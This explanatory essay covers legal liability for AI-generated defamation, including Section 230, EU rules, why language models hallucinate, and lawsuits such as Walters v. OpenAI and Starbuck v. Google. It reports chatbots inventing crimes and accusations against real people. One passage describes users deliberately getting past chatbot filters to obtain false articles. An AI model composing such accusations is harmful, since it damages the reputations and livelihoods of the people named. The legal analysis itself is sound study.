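# Who is responsible for what an AI system says: publisher liability for organisations that deploy AI-generated statements

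## What makes someone a publisher, and who stands behind an AI-generated statement

Publisher liability is the legal rule that whoever communicates a damaging falsehood to other people is responsible for it. The rule developed around newspapers, books and broadcasts written by people. Search companies, chatbot providers, ordinary businesses and newsrooms now also present text written by language models to the public, and some of that text has contained false accusations against real people. A model cannot pay damages or print a correction, so the dispute is over which organisation must. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and the deployer is the one that presents the output to other people under its own name. One company can be both: Google trains the models behind its AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, and also shows them to users. There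 is also the practical question of whether deployers take more care over their models' statements when they are liable for them.

### The elements of defamation

Defamation is the civil wrong of harming a person's reputation with a false statement. In the United States, the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, periodically summarises case law in "restatements" that courts often follow. Lyrissa Lidsky and Robert Post, the law professors drafting the new restatement on defamation, described the elements of defamation in an interview with The ALI Adviser, *Project Spotlight Restatement of the Law Third Torts Defamation and Privacy*. The statement must be a verifiable statement of fact rather than opinion, be materially false, damage the claimant's reputation and identify the claimant. It must also reach at least one third person, which lawyers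 call "publication" even when nothing is printed. Lidsky gives the example of a caller who tells you that you are a criminal. You may be distressed, but you cannot sue for defamation, because nobody else thinks less of you.

The remaining element is fault, where the law has changed most. Traditional common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that adopted it, came close to strict liability, which means liability even without carelessness. If the words were plainly damaging and plainly about the claimant, the claimant had little left to prove, according to CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a casebook chapter. It was enough that the defendant had published the words without privilege (a legal permission to speak freely, such as a witness has in court) and that they had caused financial loss or fell into a category for which courts presumed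 harm. Good faith was no excuse. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), the House of Lords upheld damages against a newspaper whose writer had invented a character with the same name as a real barrister, Artemus Jones.

American law left that position in 1964, when the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* that a public official must prove "actual malice". The Court later extended the requirement to public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not require spite. A private person has to show at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, when the statement concerns a matter of public interest. For purely private matters strict liability survives in theory, but the legal scholar Eugene Volokh notes on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy that almost all states require negligence there too. The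 new restatement draft, excerpted in The ALI Adviser's *Why Unify Libel and Slander*, treats proof of fault as a settled part of the common law and drops the old distinction between written libel and spoken slander. According to ALI's *Torts* page, ALI members approved the draft in 2026, subject to amendments.

If a newspaper wrongly reports that a plumber was convicted of theft, the plumber can win by showing that nobody checked the court record. A senator would have to show that people at the newspaper knew or suspected the report was false when they printed it.

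### Publishers, distributors and conduits

When a business passes on an author's words, its legal liability depends on how much control it has over them. A newspaper selects and edits what it prints, so it is a publisher and is liable for the content as its own. A bookshop is a distributor. It sells thousands of titles that its staff have not read, and it is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a book contained a libel. A telephone company is a conduit, which carries whatever callers say and is not liable for it.

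A distributor's liability depends on notice, meaning a message telling it that a particular statement is false. Post explained in The ALI Adviser that under the 1977 restatement, a library that received such a complaint had to take the book off the shelf or be ready to defend a lawsuit. Post and Lidsky have changed this rule in their draft to allow for new modes of communication. Post also stressed that, technically, nobody "publishes" a defamatory communication without actually knowing its content. This condition is much harder to meet when no human reads the words before they go out than when an editor has a page proof to read.

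Repeating a libel counts as publishing it. A newspaper that accurately quotes a neighbour calling a man a thief has published the accusation, and naming the neighbour does not by itself remove the newspaper's liability. The teaching notes *Software & Internet Law* list those who repeat a defamatory statement alongside the original speaker. The law firm Benesch describes republishers' liability more narrowly, as falling on those who spread a statement they know is false. These descriptions differ less than they seem to, because modern American law requires fault from a repeater as it does from an original speaker. A person who copies a chatbot's accusation into an article or a social media post therefore risks liability of their own.

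### Why online services received statutory shields

Online services did not fit these categories well. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York compared CompuServe to "an electronic, for profit library" and gave it a distributor's protection, according to FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*. In 1995 a New York state court reached the opposite result for a competitor, Prodigy, after the brokerage Stratton Oakmont sued over anonymous posts on its finance message board. According to Quartz (2026), the court treated Prodigy as the publisher of every post it missed because it had deleted others to keep the board clean. CompuServe had not checked its content, so the two rulings in effect gave companies a reason not to check theirs.

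Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, printed in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its central provision says that no provider or user of an online service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider", meaning anyone else "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of that information. A service is therefore not protected for its own words or for statements it is partly responsible for developing. Makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" are among those eligible for protection. Another provision removes the Prodigy problem by protecting services that take down objectionable material in good faith. Section 230 does not protect services from federal criminal law, intellectual property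 claims or, since 2018, certain claims over sex trafficking.

Courts soon read the statute broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online*, someone had posted a false advertisement on an AOL bulletin board telling users to phone Kenneth Zeran, who then suffered serious harassment. The court held AOL immune. The judges wrote that Congress regarded liability for others' communications as "simply another form of intrusive government regulation of speech" (quoted by the digital-rights group EFF). They also held that the immunity covers distributor liability, which they considered "merely a species" of publisher liability (quoted by Internet Library). A shielded service therefore stays immune even after being told that a post is defamatory. According to the FindLaw article, however, a provider that knows a post is defamatory and does nothing should still be liable.

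Much of the value of Section 230's protection lies in ending a case early, before the cost of evidence and trial. That advantage shrank in August 2026, when the federal appeals court for the western states held in *California v. Meta* that a company which loses its Section 230 argument in the trial court cannot immediately appeal the point. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will have to fight long and costly lawsuits over what their users wrote.

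Article 6 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) exempts a service that stores information at a user's request from liability for that information, as long as the service has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal. Against a claim for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it keeps the exemption only if it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it. A general awareness that users sometimes post illegal content does not end the exemption, but a precise and well-supported notice can. Providers have no general duty to monitor what they store, and they do not lose the exemption merely by looking for illegal content in good faith.

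The exemption in the European Union act protects a service that handles users' information neutrally. It does not cover information that comes from the provider itself, including anything developed under the provider's editorial responsibility. A provider that loses the exemption loses a defence, but national law, such as a member state's defamation law, decides whether it is liable. Whether text composed by a model is the provider's own information, under either the American or the European shield, is a separate question.

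### How a language model composes a false statement

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It answers a question by picking a likely continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The choice is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. This basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. If someone asks about a man's criminal record, the model can produce a convincing offence, court and date even if no such record exists. A false statement that the model composes itself and that appears in no source is called a hallucination.

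Statistics help explain why this happens with some facts and not others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid if used as a classifier. Models rarely make spelling errors because spelling follows patterns, but they have no pattern from which to work out a birthday. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to invent at least 20 per cent of birthdays after its initial training. The researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. This is directly relevant to defamation because most private individuals appear in the training text rarely or never.

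Later training reduces such errors but does not remove them, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the way developers grade their models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, more than admitting ignorance does. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded one half. Developers could therefore address this part of the problem by changing how they grade. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a more pessimistic result, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. It also cites evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, so a system could hold back its least certain statements.

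Connecting a model to a search engine gives it real pages to draw on but adds another source of error. When the model combines passages from several pages into one answer, it can attach a fact to the wrong person or drop the context that made it true. It can also merge two people with the same name, reporting the conviction of one and the employer of the other as facts about a single person. Gray and Block, in *Beyond the Search Bar*, report that an AI Overview said the chess grandmaster Hans Niemann had admitted to cheating against Magnus Carlsen. Niemann had denied it and had sued his accusers for $100 million. Gray and Block think the likely source was Niemann's own statements about online games he played when he was much younger. If so, the source material was accurate and the summary introduced the error.

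### Five ways of deploying generated text

Courts will have to decide whether to treat a system's owner, developer or deployer as the legal publisher, according to the lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025). The answer may depend on how the text reached its readers. The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of deployment.

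| Deployment | Who built the model | Who chose to show the text | Who could have checked it | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private chatbot answer | Usually the chatbot provider | The provider, in reply to a user's question | The provider, by testing and filters; the user, afterwards | One user |
| AI summary above search results | The search company | The search company | The search company, against the pages it retrieved; a reader who opens the links | Anyone whose search produces it |
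| Bot posting in public | The platform's own AI company or an outside developer | Whoever runs the bot, often after a user tags it | The operator, before or after posting | Anyone who reads the thread |
| Customer-service bot | Usually an outside developer | The business | The business, against its own policies and records | One customer at a time |
| News item written with AI | Usually an outside developer | The newsroom | A reporter or editor, before publication | The outlet's whole audience |

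A statement can be defamatory even if only one person other than its subject receives it. Volokh points out on The Volokh Conspiracy that defamation law has always covered personal letters and telephone calls, in answer to commentators who argue that a chatbot's reply to a single user is not really published. The small audience matters more for the amount of harm. A false accusation that a chatbot shows only to the person it accuses has not been published, as in Lidsky's telephone example, unless somebody else receives the same answer.

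Someone who typed a search query may not have wanted a written answer, so the decision to show an AI summary was more clearly the search company's. A public bot, unlike a private chatbot, can show an accusation to thousands of people in response to one person's question, and the post stays up until someone deletes it.

Customer-service bots rarely make statements about third parties. Their errors are usually about the company's own refunds, prices or conditions, so contract and consumer law are more relevant than defamation. The business is also better placed than the developer to spot these errors, because it knows its own terms. The newsroom is the only setting where a person ordinarily reads each item before the public does. Elsewhere, systems produce too much output too quickly for this, so organisations have to rely mostly on system design, sampling or complaints to catch errors.

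### Editorial responsibility

Newspapers and broadcasters also have editorial responsibility, which is a duty under a press code or broadcasting licence to answer for everything they publish, whether or not anyone sues. The European Union act uses the same idea to distinguish the news in an online newspaper, for which the publisher has editorial responsibility, from the readers' comments below it.

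This duty covers errors that defamation law does not. If a news item gives the wrong date for an election, nobody can sue for defamation, because the error damages no identifiable person's reputation, but the outlet still has to correct it. A reader can complain without proving loss or paying a lawyer, and the outlet cannot pass the complaint on to the company that trained the model. Unlike defamation law, though, the duty binds only organisations that have accepted a code or hold a licence, so it usually does not apply to a chatbot provider or an airline with a customer-service bot.

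## The legal argument over whether generated text is the company's own statement

Defamation law has no separate rule for sentences that no person wrote, so lawyers have had to work from the rules for newspapers, bookshops and websites. Eugene Volokh's *Large Libel Models* (Journal of Free Speech Law, 2023), a detailed early attempt, concludes that American law already allows people to sue AI companies over false accusations that their models generate.

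### Volokh's case for liability

Section 230 protects companies that pass on other people's messages. In *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, Volokh argues that Congress never chose to protect companies that create messages nobody had expressed before. He doesn't think it matters that a model learns all its words from text other people wrote, since human writers do too. Courts have held that a person who copies and pastes someone else's defamatory post is immune. Volokh argues that a blogger who took single words from many pages and arranged them into a new accusation would not be immune, and neither would an AI company whose model did the same. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* similarly argues that the defence that models merely "remix" their training data should fail if the claimant can prove that the false information did not exist anywhere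 before the chatbot produced it.

Immunity would also leave victims of defamation worse off here than it does on social media, where they can at least in theory sue whoever wrote the post. If the AI company were immune for a statement its model generated, the victim would have nobody to sue.

Chatbot providers warn users that answers may be wrong, but Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models* that these warnings do not prevent liability. Users who accept a provider's terms may give up their own rights, but they cannot give up the rights of the person accused, who never agreed to those terms. An accusation is also still a statement of fact when it comes with a warning. A newspaper that calls a man a child molester is still liable if it adds that the report might be inaccurate. A label saying that the text is fiction could work, but AI companies promote their chatbots as generally reliable. Volokh's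 point about third parties' rights is hard to answer. How readers understand a particular answer is less certain, because it depends on the warning's wording and position, and a Georgia court gave OpenAI's warnings significant weight in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

The claimant must also prove fault. Nobody at the company knows in advance that the model will accuse a particular man of a crime, so Volokh looks at what happens after the man complains. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he imagines that the man shows the company that no newspaper printed the quotations in its chatbot's answer and no court has a record of the supposed prosecution. Someone at the company then knows the statement is false. If the company takes no reasonable steps to block it, such as filtering answers against a list of known falsehoods, the claimant can prove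 even actual malice. Volokh compares this to *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton*, in which nobody at a newspaper had listened to tapes that supported the claimant's side. He would not require the company to investigate a genuine dispute about whether a credible source was right.

Private individuals often need to prove only negligence, and Volokh thinks a company can be negligent in how it designs its system. The claimant would have to identify a feasible alternative that would have reduced the harm without making the product much less useful. Volokh's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests removing quotation marks if the company cannot check quotations, and automatically rechecking answers that allege misconduct. When he asked ChatGPT for law professors with criminal convictions, it named a real professor and mentioned plagiarism allegations. He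 asked for more detail, and it replied that there were no such allegations. One exchange does not show how often rechecking would work, but a claimant could use this kind of evidence to argue that a safer design was available. Volokh also found no mention of defamation in OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4, although the report covered hate speech and several other harms.

### Goldberg's reply

The Harvard law professor John Goldberg reviewed Volokh's article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, in 2023. He agreed with most of it, including the conclusion that AI companies are more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms. His doubts were about what claimants could prove in practice.

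Goldberg argues that a person has a strong claim if they lose a job because the employer asked a chatbot about them and received a false accusation. It would be hard to show any harm if the person had only heard from a friend that a certain question produces a false accusation about them, and did not know whether any neighbours or colleagues had seen it. A prominent disclaimer could weaken this second claim further, since a judge or jury might doubt that anyone relied on the answer. Goldberg also points to a 2023 draft of the new restatement, which proposed that claimants without specific evidence of harm to their reputation should receive only nominal damages.

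This problem is most serious for private chatbot answers, because each one goes to a single user. The company's records might show who received the accusation, but a claimant normally sees such records only after the case has survived a motion to dismiss.

Volokh worried that liability could become excessive. Goldberg thought the greater risk was too little liability, because Congress had passed Section 230 soon after the first signs that internet companies might have to pay, and the AI industry could win similar protection.

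### Applying Section 230 step by step

A chatbot provider runs an online service, and a defamation claim treats the provider as a publisher, so whether Section 230 applies depends on who provided the information in the chatbot's output.

Courts decide this question with the "material contribution" test, which the federal appeals court for the western states applied in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In a defamation case, the unlawful element is the false and damaging accusation, so the court has to work out where it came from.

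Suppose someone falsely claims in a forum post that a customer sued a builder over an unfinished kitchen. An AI search summary could use the post in several ways.

| Output | Example | Where the false accusation came from | Likely result under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted snippet | The post's own sentence, with a link | The forum user | Protected |
| Faithful summary | "According to a forum post, a customer sued the builder" | The forum user | Possibly protected |
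| Overstated summary | "A court found that the builder defrauded a customer" | The forum user for the lawsuit, the AI system for the finding of fraud | Probably not protected for the finding of fraud |
| Invented fact | "The builder went to prison for theft" | The AI system | Probably not protected |

The easiest case is a search snippet that reproduces someone else's text. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Google was not liable for showing such text in its search results. Volokh accepts that a model which accurately summarises existing material may also be immune, even if it uses different words. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) that courts may treat an AI summary of user reviews as new content.

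Overstatement has already led to lawsuits. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models*, an index of Volokh's posts, the eighth and ninth American defamation claims over AI output allege mischaracterisation rather than invention. A summary can also mislead by omission. If a page reports that a customer sued the builder and lost, a summary that mentions only the lawsuit adds nothing false but makes the builder look worse. The material contribution test gives no clear answer here, and a court would have to compare the summary with its source. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, argue for this reason that the Section 230 analysis depends on the technical details of each system.

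A federal judge in California applied the test to generated text in March 2026, when he refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230. Investors alleged that scammers had used Meta's AI advertising tool to write and illustrate advertisements for a penny-stock scheme. The judge wrote that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' input, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the claimants said that scammers had used their likenesses in fake investment endorsements. Unlike the investors in *Bouck*, they accused Meta only of spreading the advertisements through its algorithms, not of helping to write them.

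Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover new material composed by a model. The decision is a limited precedent, because the judge had to assume that the investors' allegations were true. In June he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred their claims, so nobody established what Meta's tool had actually written. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, in *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), nonetheless describes a trend of courts hesitating to apply the protection to AI tools at this early stage. Google did not use Section 230 when it tried to get the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit dismissed.

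### Arguments for some protection

Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, told The Washington Post in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that someone challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted in Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Courts do not have to follow a legislator's later opinion, but Cox's view fits the wording of the statute.

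The law professor Jess Miers argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT and similar tools. By 2026 she had changed her view of the existing law. She told Brown that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that reflect their developers' intentions. In her view, this makes the providers at least partial creators of the output, so Section 230 does not protect them. She now expects that AI will eventually need its own immunity, designed for text that users and models produce together. Eric Goldman has similarly suggested that the law might treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent.

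Brown also considers whether the chatbot itself could be the "other" provider that Section 230 requires, because the developer sets limits on the model but cannot predict every answer. This reading would leave the victim with a claim against software, which has no money to pay damages, so it has the same flaw as full immunity.

The practical argument for protection is that liability could take useful tools away from everyone. Brown thinks smaller companies might decide the legal risk was too great. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh writes that companies facing unpredictable juries might restrict answers that name real people, so users would lose accurate information along with the errors. He also notes that manufacturers in other industries face the same costs and that the law generally still holds them liable for unsafe designs.

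Volokh's *The First Stab Theory* examines what he calls perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, that a chatbot's answer can be a useful starting point for research, much like a tip to the police, who then investigate. Volokh objects that many users will not investigate. If an AI summary falsely reports that a doctor was found guilty of malpractice, most prospective patients will choose another doctor. Checking would take time and gain them little, but the doctor could lose her practice. His objection becomes stronger as models improve, because users have less reason to check a system that is usually right.

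An essay published by the James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, proposes a compromise in which an AI company would lose Section 230 protection only if the claimant met every condition on a list, including concrete harm and the company's failure to act within a reasonable time after notice. This would protect companies from liability for errors they had no chance to correct. However, someone who lost a job because of the first false answer would have no remedy, no matter how carelessly the system was designed.

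### Whose state of mind counts

The rules on fault assume that somebody thought about a statement before publishing it, but usually nobody has done so with generated text. A company could argue that it did not communicate the statement at all, because no employee wrote or read it. Volokh replies that bookshops can be liable after notice even though their staff did not write the books. He thinks AI companies should be at least as liable as bookshops, because they built the program that generated the text.

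A claimant who is a public figure must prove what particular people knew. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court repeated the established rule that actual malice must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, these are usually the reporter and the editor. At an AI company, the responsibility may be split between the engineers who trained the model, the staff who maintain its filters and the lawyers who receive complaints. The lawyers may know that a statement is false but have no way to block it, and the engineers who could block it may never have heard of the complaint. The court did not decide who the responsible people at Google were.

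Volokh and Goldberg both expect courts to reject the argument that a company acts with actual malice simply by releasing a model it knows will sometimes produce falsehoods. Newspapers also know that some of their stories will contain errors. A public figure will therefore usually have a strong claim only over answers the model gives after a complaint. Lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government suggest that courts may also consider whether a company was reckless in how it designed, trained or deployed the model.

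The judge in *Bouck* was less willing to accept that automation leaves a company ignorant. He thought even a quick look would have raised suspicions about the advertisements, and Meta answered that software, not a person, had reviewed them. The judge called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman criticises him for not explaining whether a company knows what its software detects, or whether it deliberately avoids knowing by leaving the review to software.

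The difference affects how companies would build their systems. If a filter's warning counts as the company's knowledge, a company that shows an accusation its filter marked as doubtful has created evidence against itself, while a company without a filter has created no such evidence. This would bring back the problem that Prodigy faced before Section 230, when checking content increased a company's legal risk. Negligence law can reduce the problem by also holding a company responsible for unreasonably failing to check.

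### When the user provokes the statement

Some users deliberately get a model to make false statements, for example by asking a chatbot for an article about a neighbour's theft conviction when they know there was none. The provider can argue that the information came from the user, who supplied the accusation. But if the model adds a court, a date and a prison sentence, it has contributed something new, as the judge found Meta's tool had allegedly done for the scammers.

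The harm may also be small at first. Volokh points out that a user who deliberately gets around a chatbot's filters probably knows the result is unreliable, and so is less likely to think worse of the person it accuses. If the user shares the article, the harm is greater, and the user is then a publisher too. Miers thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately bypassed its reasonable precautions.

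That defence should not cover leading questions asked in good faith. Goldberg's example of a risky query is asking which crimes a named professor has committed. The wording implies guilt, but someone checking a job candidate might well ask this and would expect to be told if the answer was none. The defence is also weaker when a bot replies in public, because one user may provoke the accusation but everyone else who reads the thread sees it without having asked for it.

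### Whether generated text is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from restricting most speech, including through damages awards. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) argues that it probably protects AI output much as it protects human writing. The model has no views to express, but the company is trying to give reliable answers, as a newspaper's founder tries to produce reliable reporting. Readers also have an interest in receiving information, which the Supreme Court has relied on to protect advertising and foreign propaganda. The law professor Jack Balkin would give AI output weaker protection, closer to that for advertising.

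Even full protection would not make AI companies immune, since newspapers have it and still lose defamation cases. It would mainly require plaintiffs to prove fault. Volokh raises the possibility that AI companies should receive more protection than newspapers against negligence claims. A reporter can take extra care with a story about a private person and rely on the actual malice rule when writing about a senator. A model may not reliably distinguish private people from public figures, so a company worried about negligence claims might make its model's answers about both vaguer. Volokh calls this a hard question and does not settle it.

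Companies that use a free speech defence may also weaken their position under Section 230. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) describes developers' choices of training data and safeguards as expressive decisions. The more a company presents its model's answers as its own expression, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided the information.

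### Product liability as an alternative

Product liability makes manufacturers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. If it applied to chatbots, a court would treat a false accusation as a sign of a possible design fault. The claimant would not have to find an employee who knew about the statement, and the court could examine the company's testing and safeguards. This approach suits chatbots because they produce far more text than people can read.

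In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed claims to proceed over a minor's allegedly harmful conversations with a chatbot. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites the case as an example of claimants suing over a system's design rather than the publication of other people's content. Design claims are harder to apply to reputational damage. Volokh notes an argument for limiting negligent-design claims to physical injury and property damage because these are more serious. Strict liability would also probably conflict with the constitutional requirement to prove negligence in cases about public matters.

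Product liability also tends to move responsibility from the deployer to the developer. That makes sense if the fault lies in the model, but less so when a newsroom publishes a generated article without checking it, because the newsroom could have caught the error whatever the quality of the model. The two approaches can work together. Volokh, for example, borrows product liability's test for defective design to decide whether an AI company was negligent in a defamation case.

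### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle several of these questions. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230. Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked the bill in the Senate, according to Fortune (2025), and Hawley has continued to call for repealing Section 230 entirely. Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because it would ignore how systems differ and how users help produce the output.

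Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm. PolicySoup's summary, *AI LEAD Act*, lists defective design and inadequate warnings among the grounds for suing developers. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. A business that displayed an unmodified model's false statement would therefore face little new liability. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The law firm also warns that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which could raise questions of fairness and due process. The bill was still with the Senate Judiciary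 Committee in June 2026 and will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A person defamed by a chatbot is usually a third party, because someone else was using it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described the proposal as draft legislation. Trahan's proposal and the AI LEAD Act would both expand liability, whereas Goldberg had expected industry pressure to lead to a new immunity.

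## United States defamation cases over AI output

American courts have begun to answer some of these questions under existing defamation law. In June 2023, the radio host Mark Walters filed a lawsuit in Georgia, the first over a chatbot's false accusation. Volokh had counted nine such suits in the United States by June 2026. The table covers eight of them.

| Case | Product | Alleged falsehood | Stage and result |
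|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia, 2023) | ChatGPT | A radio host embezzled money from a gun-rights group | OpenAI won without a trial in May 2025 |
| *Battle v. Microsoft* (Maryland, 2023) | Bing | An aerospace consultant was a convicted criminal | Went to private arbitration in October 2024 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* (Delaware, 2025) | Meta AI | An activist took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | Settled in August 2025 |
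| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* (Minnesota, 2025) | AI Overviews | The state's attorney general had sued a solar company | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* (Illinois, 2025) | AI Overviews | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | Part of the claim survived a motion to dismiss in September 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware, 2025) | Bard, Gemini and Gemma | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
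| *Grybniak v. Google* and *Grybniak v. X* | Google's AI tools; Grok | A court had found that a businessman committed securities fraud | Complaints filed |

### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT instead described an invented case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, in which the foundation's founder was suing Mark Walters, supposedly its former treasurer, for embezzling its money and falsifying bank statements to hide the theft. According to Walters's court filing, *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), ChatGPT also produced the full text of a complaint. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of stealing from it.

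Riehl had good reason to doubt the answer. ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could not open his link and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms of use also included a warning about inaccurate answers. Riehl had seen the chatbot produce "flat-out fictional responses" before, and he had a copy of the real complaint. He established within about ninety minutes that the accusation was false, according to the court order cited in Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.

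OpenAI first moved to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's reply is not a publication, that Riehl could not have understood the reply as defamatory, and that Walters was a public figure who could not prove actual malice. Judge Tracie Cason rejected the motion in January 2024 without giving reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The lawyers Brown and Hummel (2024), in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, advised companies at the time that hallucinations might expose them to liability. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. OpenAI next asked for summary judgment, which a judge can grant when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Cason granted it on 19 May 2025 for several separate reasons.

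She held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as a statement of fact, and found that Riehl himself had not believed it. The law firm Benesch reads the ruling as giving OpenAI's disclaimer decisive weight. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) mentions the disclaimers together with Riehl's admission, which is the safer reading. The same reasoning may not apply to a job applicant's prospective employer who saw the same warnings but had no court document to check and had not seen the system give strange answers before.

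Cason also found no negligence. Haynes Boone reports that Walters had produced no testimony, documents or expert report to show that OpenAI had been careless. In his brief, Walters had asserted that OpenAI did not deny negligence and that a jury should decide the point anyway. OpenAI's expert testified that the company "leads the AI industry" in trying to reduce errors of this kind. Cason would not treat the release of an imperfect chatbot as negligence in itself, because that would have amounted to strict liability. However, the expert's evidence compared OpenAI with its competitors, and a whole industry can neglect an inexpensive precaution. Walters never proposed a safer design to the court, which Volokh thinks a claimant in this position must do.

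Actual malice mattered because Cason classed Walters as a limited-purpose public figure, meaning someone who has taken a prominent part in a particular public controversy. OpenAI defined the controversy as the advocacy work of gun-rights organisations, in which Walters was involved as a radio host. Walters objected that the accusation was about embezzlement. Nobody had been debating embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT produced the story, so in his view OpenAI had invented the controversy that made him a public figure. He compared it to the collapse of Enron, an energy trader, where the controversy was about fraud rather than energy trading. His objection has some force, since a model can attach an invented crime to anyone well known in a field, and if the whole field counts as the controversy, most such people will have to prove actual malice.

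To prove it, Walters relied on OpenAI's own warnings. The company had repeatedly told users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he probably trusted its answers "the least of anybody on Earth". In his brief, Walters compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who adds "I don't know if this is true or not". Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. Volokh and Goldberg had predicted that courts would require knowledge of the specific statement. Cason also counted OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce hallucinations in its favour.

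Finally, Walters had no damages to recover. He claimed no actual loss. Georgia law requires anyone seeking punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish) to request a correction before suing, and he had not asked OpenAI for one. Other courts do not have to follow a Georgia trial judge, and the facts were very favourable to OpenAI because the only known reader was an expert on the subject who disbelieved the answer and checked it the same day.

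### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in October 2025. Unlike Walters, he had complained to Google before suing, and he alleged that many people had seen the false statements. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his claim. At that stage she had to treat his factual allegations as true, and Google has not yet had to answer them with evidence.

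Starbuck says his dispute with Google began in December 2023, when he learned that its chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist and would, if asked, produce arguments for executing him. He complained in an X post tagging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its senior scientist Jeff Dean. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and they corresponded by email. In February 2024, after Google had combined Bard with its newer Gemini system, the employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned. Starbuck wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters.

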